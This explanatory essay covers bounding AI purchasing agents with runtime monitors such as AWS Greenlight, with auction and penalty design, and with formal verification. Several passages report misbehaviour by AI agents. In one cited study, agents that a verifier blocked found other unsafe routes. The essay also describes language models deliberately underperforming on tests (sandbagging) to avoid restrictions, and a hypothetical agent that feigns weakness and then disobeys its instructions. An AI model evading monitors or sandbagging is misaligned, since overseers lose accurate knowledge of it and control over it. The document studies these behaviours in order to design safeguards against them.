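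Labels can also protect secrets. The buyer agent reads all three bids, and the company does not want one supplier to learn another's price. If each bid is labeled "buyer only", the monitor can stop any message derived from a bid from reaching a supplier. InfoQ lists a broader rule of this kind among Dogwood's uses, which stops an agent from contacting outsiders once it has accessed confidential data.

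Labels are hard to use with language models because any word a model has read may influence any word it writes. To be safe, the monitor has to give each output the labels of everything the model has read. Under this rule, the buyer agent could no longer write to any supplier after reading the bids, even to place the order.

Designers can avoid some of this by keeping sensitive values out of the model's text. The payer agent could ask to pay "the registered account for this order", and the payment tool would look up the account number. A fixed program could compare the bids, then send the winner an order and the others a standard rejection. The company would have to decide only once that these messages reveal nothing they shouldn't.

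### AWS Greenlight

Someone still has to write these rules and check that they are consistent with each other. In December 2026 AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service for this work. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* reports that Greenlight blocks agents from all tools and network destinations by default and lets the customer decide which to allow. A language model drafts rules from documents the customer selects, such as operating procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls.

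Greenlight then checks the draft using automated reasoning, in which a program applies mathematical logic. It searches for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. In the purchasing department, the search might find that the payer agent, which isn't allowed to open the suppliers' bids, can still read them through a reporting tool. The team can see which recorded calls a change would have blocked before accepting it. Greenlight sends approved rules to AWS's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox (a closed environment for running an agent).

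ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports that AWS chief executive Matt Garman said in the launch speech that, with the service's proofs, agents "never break their specified rules". Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* gives a more careful account, based on an interview with Bice, who spoke for AWS. He said that a proof covers only the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled, and that Greenlight is one tool among several.

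This caveat matters because a language model drafts the rules. A search for conflicts finds rules that contradict each other, but it misses a draft that limits single payments instead of an order's total, because that draft contradicts no other rule. Bice also said that people must settle any conflicts the search finds. Amazon's announcement describes creating rules in minutes or hours, but Bice declined to give a general estimate of the time and cost.

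Garman argued for the service on the grounds that an error rate of 0.1% per step leaves only about a 35% chance (more precisely, 37%) of completing 1,000 steps correctly. But a monitor can't prevent most errors of this kind, such as a misread delivery note, so Greenlight could help the company much more with Bound 1 than with Bound 2.

Support for multi-agent systems is only planned. Until it arrives, the company would have to check combinations of agents itself, for instance with the kind of system model that exposed the reused signature. It should also ask whether a Greenlight proof covers rules about past actions, such as the running total. When AWS released Dogwood, the formal analysis available for Cedar did not cover such rules.

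### Whether blocked agents still finish the job

A monitor that blocks bad payments can't ensure that an agent completes good ones. Expansión's *Limitar los agentes de IA los haría inservibles, pero darles libertad completa* (2026), a report on Greenlight, says that agents lose some of their usefulness under tight restrictions and behave in unforeseen ways without them. One way to measure both sides of this trade-off is the safe success rate, the share of tasks completed correctly without breaking a safety rule.

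*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or orders in a database. The experiment used 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. It tested two small open-weight language models (models that anyone can download), GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 runs.

Sah and colleagues compared three designs. In the first, the language model acted directly. In the second, the same model also served as a planner and as a verifier that checked each action before it took effect. The third design added the explicit safety rules to the verifier's instructions. The verifier returned a rejected action with an explanation, and the agent could try up to three times. After a third rejection, the system carried out the last proposal anyway.

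The table compares the first and third designs. Success means reaching the right result, and it is "safe" if no rule was broken and "unsafe" if at least one was.

| Language model and tasks | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier with rules | Unsafe success, no verifier | Unsafe success, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
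| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

For GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant actions. Yet the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings, including those with the second design. Dantas and colleagues explain that blocked agents found other unsafe routes. The experiment does not strongly support either the claim that the monitor kept the agents within bounds or the claim that it made them useless.

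The bound did not hold, because even with the rules in place, GPT-OSS-20B broke at least one of them and still completed the task in more than a fifth of all runs. The verifier was the same language model as the agent it was checking, so the two probably shared blind spots. A high interception rate also protects less when an agent can keep trying. If a verifier had an independent 94% chance of catching each violation, an agent that attempted ten would get at least one through 46% of the time. The rule about third rejections explains very little, because only 28 runs reached a third rejection and only one of those succeeded.

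The agents performed about as badly without the verifier, with a safe success rate between 0% and 2.6%. The verifier raised that rate for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks. The two designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the design without one. Agents rarely recovered after a rejection, succeeding about 21% of the time in the simpler tasks and almost never in the harder retail ones.

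A monitor that enforced the same rules without exception would have turned the unsafe successes into failures. The bound would have held, but the agents would have completed almost no tasks unless they adapted. Sah and colleagues recommend a step toward such a monitor, a fixed program that rejects any identifier not returned by an earlier tool call. They have not tested this program, which resembles AWS's rule about account numbers.

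The company needs to track both violations and the share of orders the purchasing agents complete, because an audit that counted only violations would miss orders left unfinished. If the monitor blocks every unsigned large payment and the agents complete 5% of the month's 10,000 orders, Bound 1 holds, but people have to finish the other 9,500.

It is unclear how far this result applies to other agents. Dantas and colleagues point out that it rests on a single study and needs independent replication, and Sah and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models may recover differently.

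*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on its benchmark, SafeActBench. The benchmark has 656 cases in six fields, including customer service, finance and healthcare. In most of these cases, an agent must use its tools to establish certain facts before it may act. Before refunding a charge, for example, it must confirm that the charge is a duplicate, and evidence about another charge of the same amount does not count. A fixed program checks the record of each run and counts a correct refund as a failure if the agent made it without this evidence.

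Across ten combinations of a language model and the software that runs it, agents succeeded in 37.7% to 67.2% of cases. The tasks differed from those in the earlier experiment and no monitor blocked any actions, but the success criterion was similarly strict. The earlier experiment's safe success rate of below 5% therefore probably reflects its small models more than a general limit on agents.

SafeActBench also found that agents were better at judging a given action than at investigating and acting themselves. They were right in 77.9% to 97.7% of cases when they only had to say whether to allow, block or defer an action, but succeeded in only 31.3% to 61.1% when they had to investigate and then take a single action. Many stopped investigating too early or acted before they had the evidence, although they usually acted correctly once they had it. An approver agent that answers test questions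 about invoices well may therefore still clear a live invoice before opening the delivery note. A monitor can block the approval until the agent opens the note, but the invoice gets paid only if the agent then opens it.

Better refusals may help with this. Sah and colleagues suggest that a verifier should tell the agent how to complete the task safely instead of only rejecting the action. The company can also estimate how much review work a new rule would create before enforcing it. AWS's gateway has a mode that logs a rule's decisions without enforcing them. If the log shows that the rule would have held 300 of last month's payments, someone will have to review about that many each month. The log can't show how the agents would have reacted to a refusal, though, so the company can measure the safe success rate only in a trial with enforcement switched on.

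## Setting prices, penalties and deposits so that breaking the bound does not pay

A runtime monitor can hold back the company's own payments, but it cannot control what an outside supplier's agent bids. To stay within Bound 3 in the constructed purchasing department, the company has to set its terms so that suppliers gain nothing by pushing the price up.

### When honesty is the best choice

A supplier's true cost is private information, meaning that it affects the outcome but only the supplier knows it. The company wants suppliers to reveal their costs, but they may profit from misstating them.

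Whether they profit depends on the payment rule. Suppose the company pays the winner whatever it bid. A supplier with a cost of €80 then earns nothing by bidding €80, so it will ask for more. If its only rival is equally likely to bid €90 or €100, a bid of €89 always wins and earns €9. A bid of €99 earns €19 but wins only half the time, for an average of €9.50, so the supplier should bid €99. But if the rival bids €90 three times out of four, €89 is better.

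Economists analyse such situations by looking for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each agent, where no agent would gain by changing only its own. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each agent knows its own private information but only the probabilities of everyone else's, and its strategy gives it the highest average profit.

Some rules give each agent a dominant strategy, which does at least as well as any other strategy whatever the other agents do, so agents don't have to guess what the others will do. A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive-compatible if honesty is a dominant strategy for every agent. It is Bayesian incentive-compatible, a weaker property, if honesty by everyone is a Bayesian equilibrium. The stronger property is more useful to a company dealing with other firms' agents, because the company doesn't need to know what those agents believe about one another.

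### Why the second-price auction works

Bidding one's true cost is a dominant strategy in the second-price auction, which pays the lowest bidder the second-lowest bid. To see why, let *c* be a supplier's true cost and *m* the lowest bid among its rivals. If the supplier bids below *m*, it wins, receives *m* and earns *m* − *c*. If it bids above *m*, it loses and earns nothing.

- Suppose *m* is higher than *c*. An honest bid of *c* wins and earns *m* − *c*. Any other winning bid earns exactly the same, and a losing bid earns nothing.
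- Suppose *m* is lower than *c*. An honest bid loses the auction and earns nothing. The only way to change that is to bid below *m*, win, and lose money on the order.

If *m* equals *c*, the supplier earns nothing no matter what it bids. So a supplier can never earn more than it would by bidding honestly. If the true costs are €80, €90 and €100, the €80 supplier therefore wins and receives €90, the most that Bound 3 allows.

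The proof treats each order in isolation. If the company remembers the €80 bid and refuses to pay more than €82 next time, the supplier loses money later by bidding honestly today. The proof also assumes that the company follows its own rule. A dishonest company could add a fake bid of €81 and pay the winner €81 instead of €90.

### How two suppliers break the bound

Suppose the suppliers with costs of €80 and €90 coordinate. The €90 supplier bids €110, while the third supplier still bids its true cost of €100. The €80 supplier wins as before, but the second-lowest bid is now €100, so the company pays €10 more than Bound 3 allows.

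The theorem still holds, because it only covers what one supplier can gain by changing its own bid. The €90 supplier gives up nothing by helping, since it would have lost anyway, and the winner can pass it part of the extra €10. The bids don't reveal the coalition, because three honest suppliers with costs of €80, €100 and €110 would have submitted the same bids, and €100 would then have been the right price.

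Collusion between suppliers is hard to prevent by design. Whenever a losing supplier's bid can raise the winner's payment, the two can gain by coordinating. If the payment depended on the winner's own bid, the winner would have a reason to exaggerate. Only a price that the company fixes before anyone bids is safe from both kinds of manipulation.

With a fixed price of €85, the €80 supplier would accept and Bound 3 would hold whatever the suppliers had agreed among themselves. But at €75 nobody would accept the order, and at €95 the company would break the bound even without collusion. To choose the right price, the company would need to know the suppliers' rough costs, which the auction was meant to reveal.

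Even a fixed price leaves some room for collusion. Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025) show in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* that when there are fewer items than willing buyers, colluders can claim items they don't want at that price and pass them to partners who do. In the purchasing department, the €90 supplier could accept an €85 order that it cannot fill profitably, win the draw among those who accepted, and hand the job to the €80 supplier. The company pays the same price, but an honest rival has a smaller chance of getting the order.

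### What resistance to coalitions costs

Kudva and colleagues use the strictest model of collusion, in which the members of a coalition act as a single bidder, share all their information and pay one another freely. Few mechanisms can withstand this, so theorists often use weaker requirements. A *t*-truthful mechanism protects only against coalitions of up to *t* members. In a group-strategyproof mechanism, no coalition can make one member better off without making another worse off. The second-price auction is not even group-strategyproof, because collusion benefits the €80 supplier and costs the €90 supplier nothing.

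One approach is to pay colluders to reveal themselves. *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?* (Aryal and Gabrielli, 2015) studies a rule by Chen and Micali in which each bidder reports both its cost and its coalition. The lowest bidder still wins, but the company pays it the lowest bid from outside its coalition. The suppliers with costs of €80 and €90 would declare their coalition, and the winner would receive €100. They would have no reason to lie, and the order would always go to the cheapest supplier. But €100 is the same price that secret collusion produced, so the rule gets honest reports at the expense of Bound 3.

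Aryal and Gabrielli estimated the extra cost from records of Californian highway contracts between 2002 and 2008. It was 1.6% of construction spending if four suspicious firms had formed a ring, and 5% if fourteen had. Statistical tests had flagged these firms, but nobody had proved that they colluded. The state would also have to promise not to prosecute firms that declared a coalition. The study considers each auction separately, but Aryal and Gabrielli concede that repeated use might encourage collusion. In the purchasing example, forming a coalition and declaring it would be worth €10 per order.

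Other designs have different drawbacks. *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (2015) gives a rule under which no coalition can gain by lying together, but every agent ends up with zero or negative profit, so outside suppliers would decline to bid. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) proves that suppliers who would all lose the auction by bidding honestly cannot all gain by colluding to win it. The proof does not cover the purchasing example, because that coalition includes the supplier who would win if everyone bid honestly.

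Kudva and colleagues propose using a machine-learning classifier to predict which bidders are colluding. Their mechanism sets a single price using only the bids of those classified as honest, serves them first, and offers any remaining items to the suspected colluders at the same price. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy for everyone, including the coalition, if the classifier makes no mistakes; otherwise it remains dominant for the honest bidders, but colluders may be able to profit. The mechanism suits large auctions for many identical items better than a market with three suppliers, where a coalition of two leaves only one honest bid for setting the price.

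A simpler remedy is to invite more suppliers to bid, because the lowest bid from outside a coalition limits what the coalition can charge. If a fourth supplier with a cost of €92 bids honestly, the coalition can raise the price only to €92, and the overcharge falls from €10 to €2. This works only if the new supplier stays out of the coalition.

### How large a penalty has to be

If the company keeps the second-price auction, it can try to make collusion unprofitable with fines. Let *g* be the coalition's joint gain on an order, *q* the probability that the company detects the collusion, and *F* the total fine its members pay. Let *f* be the probability that the company wrongly accuses two honest suppliers and makes them pay the same fine.

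Colluding brings in *g* and costs *qF* in fines on average. Honest bidding costs *fF* on average because of false accusations. Collusion therefore doesn't pay if *g* − *qF* is less than −*fF*, which rearranges to:

(*q* − *f*)*F* > *g*

In the example, *g* is €10. The fine and its cost to honest suppliers then depend on the quality of detection:

| Chance of catching collusion (*q*) | Chance of a false accusation (*f*) | Fine per order must exceed | Average cost to two honest suppliers at that fine |
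|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1% | about €42 | €0.42 per order |
| 5% | 1% | €250 | €2.50 per order |
| 5% | 4% | €1,000 | €40 per order |

Fines can deter collusion even when the detection rate is low, provided the false accusation rate is much lower. When the two rates are close, honest suppliers are fined almost as often as colluders, so the fine must be very large to deter collusion, and when the rates are equal, no fine can deter it.

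The fine must also leave honest suppliers willing to bid, a condition that economists call individual rationality. With a fine of €250 and a 1% rate of false accusations, each of the two suppliers loses €1.25 per order on average. A supplier that wins one order in three, at a profit of €10 each, earns about €3.33 per order before fines and will probably stay. One that wins only one order in ten earns €1 per order before fines, so it would lose an average of €0.25 per order by bidding.

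Suppose the €90 supplier leaves for this reason. The two remaining suppliers have costs of €80 and €100, so the auction price under honest bidding rises to €100, the same price the company would have paid the coalition.

To avoid this, the company could pay each of the two suppliers €1.25 per order for taking part. This wouldn't weaken the deterrent, because the suppliers would receive it whether or not they colluded. If both were honest, the fines from false accusations would cover the payments on average. But a company that keeps the fines profits from every accusation, so it should not decide who is guilty.

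### Who decides that a supplier colluded

Courts rarely get a confession of collusion, and bids alone are weak evidence. Aryal and Gabrielli call detection from bids "perilous", although they had to rely on it to find their suspects. One of their tests checks whether two firms' bids are still correlated after accounting for factors such as each firm's distance from the site and spare capacity. Honest supplier agents built on the same language model might fail this test because they estimate costs in the same way. False accusations could therefore be more common among AI agents than among the construction firms.

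Kudva and colleagues find that, in their auction, treating an honest bidder as a colluder does more damage than missing a colluder. The penalty formula leads to a similar conclusion. Starting from a 5% detection rate and a 1% false-accusation rate, the required fine rises from €250 to €500 if detection falls by two percentage points or false accusations rise by two. But the average cost to the honest pair is €15 per order with more false accusations, compared with €5 with lower detection.

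A larger fine does not help if colluding suppliers can persuade the judge to convict them no more often than innocent ones. Suppose a language model decides each case after reading the suppliers' explanations, and skilful excuses reduce a colluding supplier's chance of a guilty verdict from 25% to 1%. If innocent suppliers are also found guilty 1% of the time, colluding does not raise a supplier's expected fine, so even a fine of a million euros would not deter collusion.

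Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, derives a comparable limit for agents that receive payment for advice. Honest advice is the best choice if:

γ > *D* + 2*L*ε

Here γ is how much more an honest report earns than a dishonest one under an independent evaluator, and *D* is the agent's own interest in the decision. *L* measures how strongly the payment depends on the evaluator's verdict, and ε is how far the agent's report can shift the probabilities of that verdict. Doubling every payment doubles γ and *L* but leaves *D* unchanged, so larger payments can outweigh the agent's interest in the decision but not its influence over the evaluator. If γ is €10, *L* is €100 and ε is 0.06, the last term is €12, which exceeds γ. Doubling the payments raises γ to €20 but also raises the last term to €24.

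Della Penna's solution lets advice influence the decision but bases the adviser's payment on evidence that the adviser did not supply, such as a later audit. The purchasing company could judge collusion from delivery records and bank transfers between suppliers, if it can get them. Della Penna does not claim to solve collusion, and a coalition could still corrupt the evidence if one member supplies the evidence that determines another's payment.

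### Deposits, escrow and insurance

An agent usually owns nothing, so any fine falls on the firm that runs it. That firm may be new, have an empty account or have closed by the time the case is decided. If the two colluders have only €50 between them, they can pay only €50 of a €250 fine. At a 5% detection rate and a 1% false-accusation rate, that payment reduces the average profit from colluding by only €2, while the gain is €10.

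The company can require a deposit and keep it if the supplier breaks the rules. The amount needed depends on how long collusion can continue before an audit. Two suppliers who colluded on all 10,000 orders in a month would gain €100,000. A monthly audit that caught 5% of these orders would lead to 500 fines of €250, or €125,000 in total. A deposit of a few hundred euros would cover the fine for only a single order. Tying up €125,000 is expensive for small suppliers, which may leave and so reduce competition. More frequent audits would allow smaller deposits.

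Escrow protects both sides of a single transaction. A third party holds the buyer's money and releases it to the seller only after the goods or services arrive as agreed. The buyer cannot withdraw the money without a valid reason. But escrow adds little protection against inflated prices, because a colluding supplier may deliver exactly what it promised.

An insurer takes on a specified loss in return for a premium, which makes compensation more certain but can weaken deterrence. If an insurer pays a supplier's fine for collusion, the supplier loses only what the insurer later adds to its premium. A deposit meant to discourage misconduct should therefore come from the supplier's own funds.

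### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines these arrangements in the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposed set of rules for payments to AI agents. The standard specifies when money moves and who bears the loss if a job fails, but does not try to change the agent's behaviour. Some of the researchers work at Microsoft and Google DeepMind, but the proposal does not represent their employers' views.

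Each job starts with a signed agreement that defines success, deadlines and payment. For jobs such as preparing a report, the customer risks only the fee, so escrow is enough. The customer locks the fee in escrow, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether the fee goes to the agent or back to the customer.

Jobs such as trading require the customer to hand over money before anyone can verify the result. The standard treats this money separately from the fee. An underwriter assesses the risk, quotes a premium and may require collateral, which is a deposit from the firm that provides the agent. The customer's money is released only once the necessary people have signed and either the insurance is in place or a human has explicitly accepted the full risk. The process is a state machine, in which each state permits only certain actions, so a model checker could search it for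 a path that releases money too soon.

In one example, an agent exchanges $10 for Canadian dollars. Its fee is $2, the premium is $0.20 and the collateral is $1. If the agent loses the $10 in a way the policy covers, the provider forfeits the $1 and the underwriter pays the other $9, up to the policy's limit.

The customer is well protected, but these amounts would not deter theft. Even if it were certain to be caught, a provider that stole the $10 would lose only its $2 fee and $1 of collateral, leaving it $7 ahead. To make theft unprofitable, the underwriter would need larger collateral, legal action or the threat of refusing future cover.

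Hua and colleagues tested the arrangement only in a simulation of 5,000 jobs, with an average failure probability of 15%. When the underwriter knew each job's true risk and charged exactly the expected loss, customers insured 44.6% of jobs, and their average loss was 61% lower than when no insurance was available. When the premium was twice the expected loss, customers insured only 12.6% of jobs, and the reduction in losses fell to 24%.

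At the lower premium, the underwriter finished 1,412 units of money in debt. Premiums and claims balance on average in this setup, so the debt came from bad luck, but such a loss can still bankrupt an insurer without reserves. Poor risk estimates led to a much larger debt of 67,483 for an underwriter that failed to recognise any risk. Its insurance was so cheap that 82% of jobs had it. The simulation let this underwriter keep paying claims while in debt, but a real one could have paid customers only until its reserves ran out.

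The simulation cannot show whether deposits make agents behave better, because each job's chance of failure was fixed in advance. In the runs that varied the premium, failures fell by 12% to 23%, but only because demands for collateral stopped some risky jobs from going ahead.

### Harms that money cannot bound

Compensation works best when people can agree on the size of a loss, as with an unauthorised transfer. Hua and colleagues list harms with no agreed monetary value, including defamation, biased outputs, loss of privacy and psychological harm. A contract can still set a payment for these harms, but paying €1,000 for leaking someone's medical records doesn't limit the harm to €1,000 or make the records private again.

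Compensation also covers a loss only up to the policy's limit and the funds available, and it does not bound the number of failures. If the payer agent sends ten wrong payments in a month of 10,000 orders, full reimbursement restores the company's money, but the department has still broken Bound 2. A refund also cannot replace the human signature that Bound 1 requires before a large payment goes out.

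### Checking the mechanism with a program

The argument for the second-price auction has only two cases, but other mechanisms have several rounds, random choices or many products. A designer can easily overlook a way to profit by lying under such rules, so researchers have developed ways to check them by computer.

*Formal Verification of Bayesian Mechanisms* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2022) uses Probabilistic Strategy Logic, which extends strategy logic with probabilities. The paper models an auction as a system whose steps follow the auction's rules and whose final states record the winner and the payments. The logic can express the probability of each outcome when every agent follows a given strategy. An agent's expected profit is the sum of each outcome's profit multiplied by its probability, which is how the €9.50 for the €99 bid was calculated.

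Bayesian incentive compatibility then becomes a condition on every supplier, every cost it might have and every alternative strategy *t*:

E(*t*, others honest | cost) ≤ E(honest, others honest | cost)

E stands for the supplier's expected profit, given its own cost. The condition means that no supplier expects to gain by being dishonest while the others are honest. A similar formula expresses individual rationality, which requires that expected profit never fall below zero. Mittelmann and colleagues apply both conditions to the dAGVA mechanism, a classic design. The mechanism satisfies the first condition but not the second, so some agents would do better not to take part.

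The method assumes that each agent has a finite list of possible costs and that everyone knows the probability of each cost. The company would have to estimate those probabilities for its suppliers. Agents must also follow memoryless strategies, since the problem is undecidable if they can remember everything. Even then, the memory needed for the check can grow exponentially with the size of the system model, and far faster with the length of the formula. Mittelmann and colleagues show that the check is possible in principle and illustrate it with known auctions, but they report no running times.

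The formula above allows only one supplier at a time to change its strategy, so it would not reveal the coalition. To detect the coalition, an engineer would have to think of writing another formula that lets two suppliers change their strategies together and compares their combined profits. The second-price auction would fail that check.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant can establish a result for any number of bidders and any costs. Someone writes the proof in a formal language, and the program checks every step. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) describes a proof, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, that honest bidding is a dominant strategy in the second-price auction. The proof takes 404 lines across six files.

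A correct theorem doesn't help if the software that runs the auction contains a mistake. *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (2013) addresses this problem by generating the program directly from the definition that Isabelle has checked. It covers a more general auction in which participants can bid on combinations of products. *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* (2015) instead starts from the auction's code and verifies that truthful bidding is optimal. Either method could assure suppliers that the program calculates the price correctly, but neither would stop the company from entering an invented bid of €81.

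Language models have made these proofs much easier to produce. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) is a library of machine-checked results in economics and computer science, including work on auctions. Language models write the proofs for Lean, another proof assistant, which accepts only correct ones. The library covers 20 complete research papers in almost a million lines of code. People don't have to read most of it, but they must check that each formal statement matches what the paper claims, and Garg reports that errors are most common in this translation. For example, a valid theorem about honest bidding could define a "deviation" as a change by one bidder, and a reader might not notice that this leaves out coalitions.

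### Certificates for learned auctions

For many auctions with several products, nobody knows which rules raise the most revenue while keeping bidders honest. Researchers therefore train neural networks to calculate the winners and payments from the bids. One such network, RegretNet, is trained to minimise regret, which is the most a bidder could gain by lying. According to *ProportionNet* (2020), RegretNet estimates regret by starting from a bid and repeatedly adjusting it in whichever direction increases the bidder's profit. This search can miss a profitable lie, so finding none is evidence that bidders cannot gain by lying but does not prove it.

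*Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) replaces the search with integer programming, which can bound the gain from every possible lie. This requires rebuilding part of the network from piecewise-linear functions. The paper certifies several small auctions, including one with two bidders and two items, a setting for which no optimal auction was known. Larger networks quickly become too difficult to check.

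*Statistically Truthful Auctions via Acceptance Rule* (2024) offers a less demanding alternative that works with almost any network. It limits the largest possible regret with high probability rather than with certainty. As with the audit of 30,000 orders, the limit is reliable only to the extent that the data match the bidders who take part.

Suppose the company obtained an exact certificate that no supplier could gain more than €0.50 by lying on its own. The certificate would remain valid even if two supplier agents lied together and shared a €10 gain. It would also remain valid if an agent's language model misinterpreted the rules and the agent therefore bid €95 on an order that cost it €80.

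## Incentives for agents whose goals and abilities are unknown

The second-price auction assumes that each supplier agent wants profit for its firm, and that the company lacks only one fact, the supplier's cost. With a new AI agent, a company may know much less. Suppose the purchasing department in the constructed example replaces the language model behind its own buyer agent. The new agent's preferences emerged from training, so management doesn't know whether it will tend to overspend. Management also can't be sure what the agent can do, because an agent can perform below its ability in tests. A bidder only submits a number, but the buyer agent places orders, so it may report its goals and abilities honestly and then ignore the plan it receives.

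*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends mechanism design to agents whose goals and abilities are unknown. It is a preliminary draft with proofs and simple examples but no experiments.

### Abilities that an agent can hide but not fake

In this framework, an agent's type consists of its preferences, the actions it can carry out and the information it can obtain. The agent knows its type, but the designer knows only how probable each type is. The agent first reports a type. The mechanism then provides a recommended plan and a schedule of rewards for each possible action. Next, the agent privately learns something about the situation, acts, and receives the reward for its action in addition to any value the action itself had for it.

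A "report" can be any behaviour the company bases later decisions on, such as a test score, a track record or a proposed tool call. Permissions can be treated as extreme rewards, because a reward of minus infinity is equivalent to a prohibition.

The framework assumes that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one. A capable agent can fail a hard test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but a weak agent cannot pass it. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which language models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) raises the same concern about agents that work for other agents, which may also do best by withholding information. Assuming that abilities cannot be faked makes the designer's task easier, because the mechanism has to deter only the lies that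 an agent can back up. The assumption fails if a weak agent has seen the test's answers.

### Honesty, obedience and commitment

A designer could choose from endless schemes of questions, replies and rewards. The revelation principle, a classical result that Bergemann and colleagues prove for their setting, narrows the search to direct mechanisms in which the agent reports its type, receives a plan, and does best by reporting truthfully and following the plan. Any outcome that some scheme can achieve is also achievable by a mechanism of this kind. The proof constructs the direct mechanism from the agent's strategy in the original scheme. If a type would have sent a certain message and then taken a certain action, the direct mechanism sends that message on its behalf and recommends that action.

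Incentives must discourage an agent from combining lies with disobedience, as well as from doing either alone. A buyer agent might pretend to be weak so that the company supervises it lightly, then disobey its instructions by placing a complicated order that a weak agent could not have arranged. It might gain nothing from the lie or the disobedience alone, so checking for each separately could miss the combination.

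The company must also be able to commit to its rules. If it promises an honest agent wide permissions but withdraws them once the agent has revealed its abilities, honesty is no longer the agent's best choice. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a designer who cannot restrict the agent's options or punish it, and can only run tests that the agent cannot tell apart from real work. According to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* (2024), enough tests can screen out a misaligned agent or discipline it as well as the designer likes, and the screening still works if the designer cannot commit to its rules.

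### Which behaviour rewards can produce

No reward can induce certain behaviours. Suppose the buyer agent is either lavish or thrifty, and the company wants to give the lavish type a small budget and the thrifty type a large one. The lavish type values the large budget at 10 and the small one at 4. The thrifty type values them at 3 and 2. To stop the lavish type from claiming to be thrifty, the company must attach an extra reward of at least 6 to the small budget. But the thrifty type will then claim to be lavish, because it loses only 1 by taking the small budget and gains at least 6 from the reward.

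A designer can spot the problem in advance with a simple sum. If the two types swapped places, the lavish type would gain 6 and the thrifty type would lose 1, for a total gain of 5. Rewards cannot change this total, because each type would give up the reward the other collects. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a designer can implement a policy only if no cycle of possible lies, in which each type poses as the next, has a positive total gain.

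Hidden abilities break some of these circles. If only the lavish type can pass a certain test, the company can reserve the extra reward for agents that pass it. The thrifty type then can't get that reward by claiming to be lavish, so a reward of 6 works.

The full condition applies the same test to what an agent learns after its report, so the agent must not gain by acting as if it had learned something else. With finitely many types, a program can check one proposed policy in polynomial time, but finding the best policy can take much longer. The condition covers rewards that depend on the report and the action, but not rewards that also depend on the true state of the world.

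### A spending limit for the buyer agent

The permissions example in the paper translates easily into purchasing. Let θ be what an order ought to cost, *a* what the agent spends, and *b* its bias, meaning how much it would like to overspend. All three are in units of €10,000, and θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The payoffs are:

company: −(*a* − θ)²
agent: −(*a* − θ − *b*)²

Because errors are squared, doubling an error quadruples the loss. Without a limit, the agent spends θ + *b*. The company cannot observe θ, so it sets a limit. A low limit curbs overspending but also blocks large orders that the department needs. If the company knew the bias *b*, and it was at most ½, the best limit would be 1 − *b*, or the largest order the agent can handle if that is lower.

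Suppose the new agent is equally likely to be a basic type, which can handle orders of up to €8,000, or an advanced type, which can handle €10,000.

| | Basic type overspends by | Advanced type overspends by | Ideal limits (basic, advanced) | Best limits the company can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced type is less biased | €4,000 | €1,000 | €6,000, €9,000 | €6,000, €9,000 |
| Advanced type is more biased | €1,000 | €4,000 | €8,000, €6,000 | about €7,100 for both |

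When the advanced type is less biased, a test sorts the agents perfectly. The company allows €9,000 to an agent that passes and €6,000 to one that fails. The advanced type has no reason to fail on purpose, and the basic type cannot pass. Bergemann and colleagues prove that whenever bias falls as capability rises, testing works as well as knowing the agent's type.

When the advanced type is more biased, the ideal limits give it a reason to sandbag, since deliberately failing the test raises its limit from €6,000 to €8,000. To prevent this, a schedule must never give a higher limit for a lower score. The best such schedule sets a single limit of 1 − √((0.1² + 0.4²)/2), or about 0.71, whatever the score. The company's average loss is then 0.047, compared with 0.042 if it could see the agent's type and 0.049 if it announced the ideal limits and let the advanced type sandbag.

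The theorem assumes that the designer knows how bias varies with capability, but a company with a new agent may have little evidence about this. If the company wrongly expects the advanced type to be less biased, limits of €6,000 and €9,000 produce an average loss of 0.064, about the same as no limits. The theorem also compares only upper limits on spending, and other kinds of permission might do slightly better.

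A related example concerns the value of understanding an agent before deploying it. Every type of agent has the same abilities, so testing again reveals nothing and a single limit is best. The designer chooses between training methods, some of which reduce the average bias but make the bias harder to predict. In one calculation, a designer who cannot set limits picks a method with an average bias of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11. A designer who can set the best limit picks a method with an average of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20, because the limit prevents the worst overspending.

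### Scoring agents on reports about each other

With two or more agents, the company can use one agent's report to check another's. Suppose two approver agents inspect every invoice. Half of the invoices are valid, and neither agent sees a fault in those. When an invoice is faulty, exactly one agent sees the fault, and each is equally likely to see it. Both agents prefer to approve everything, but the company wants to pay only valid invoices.

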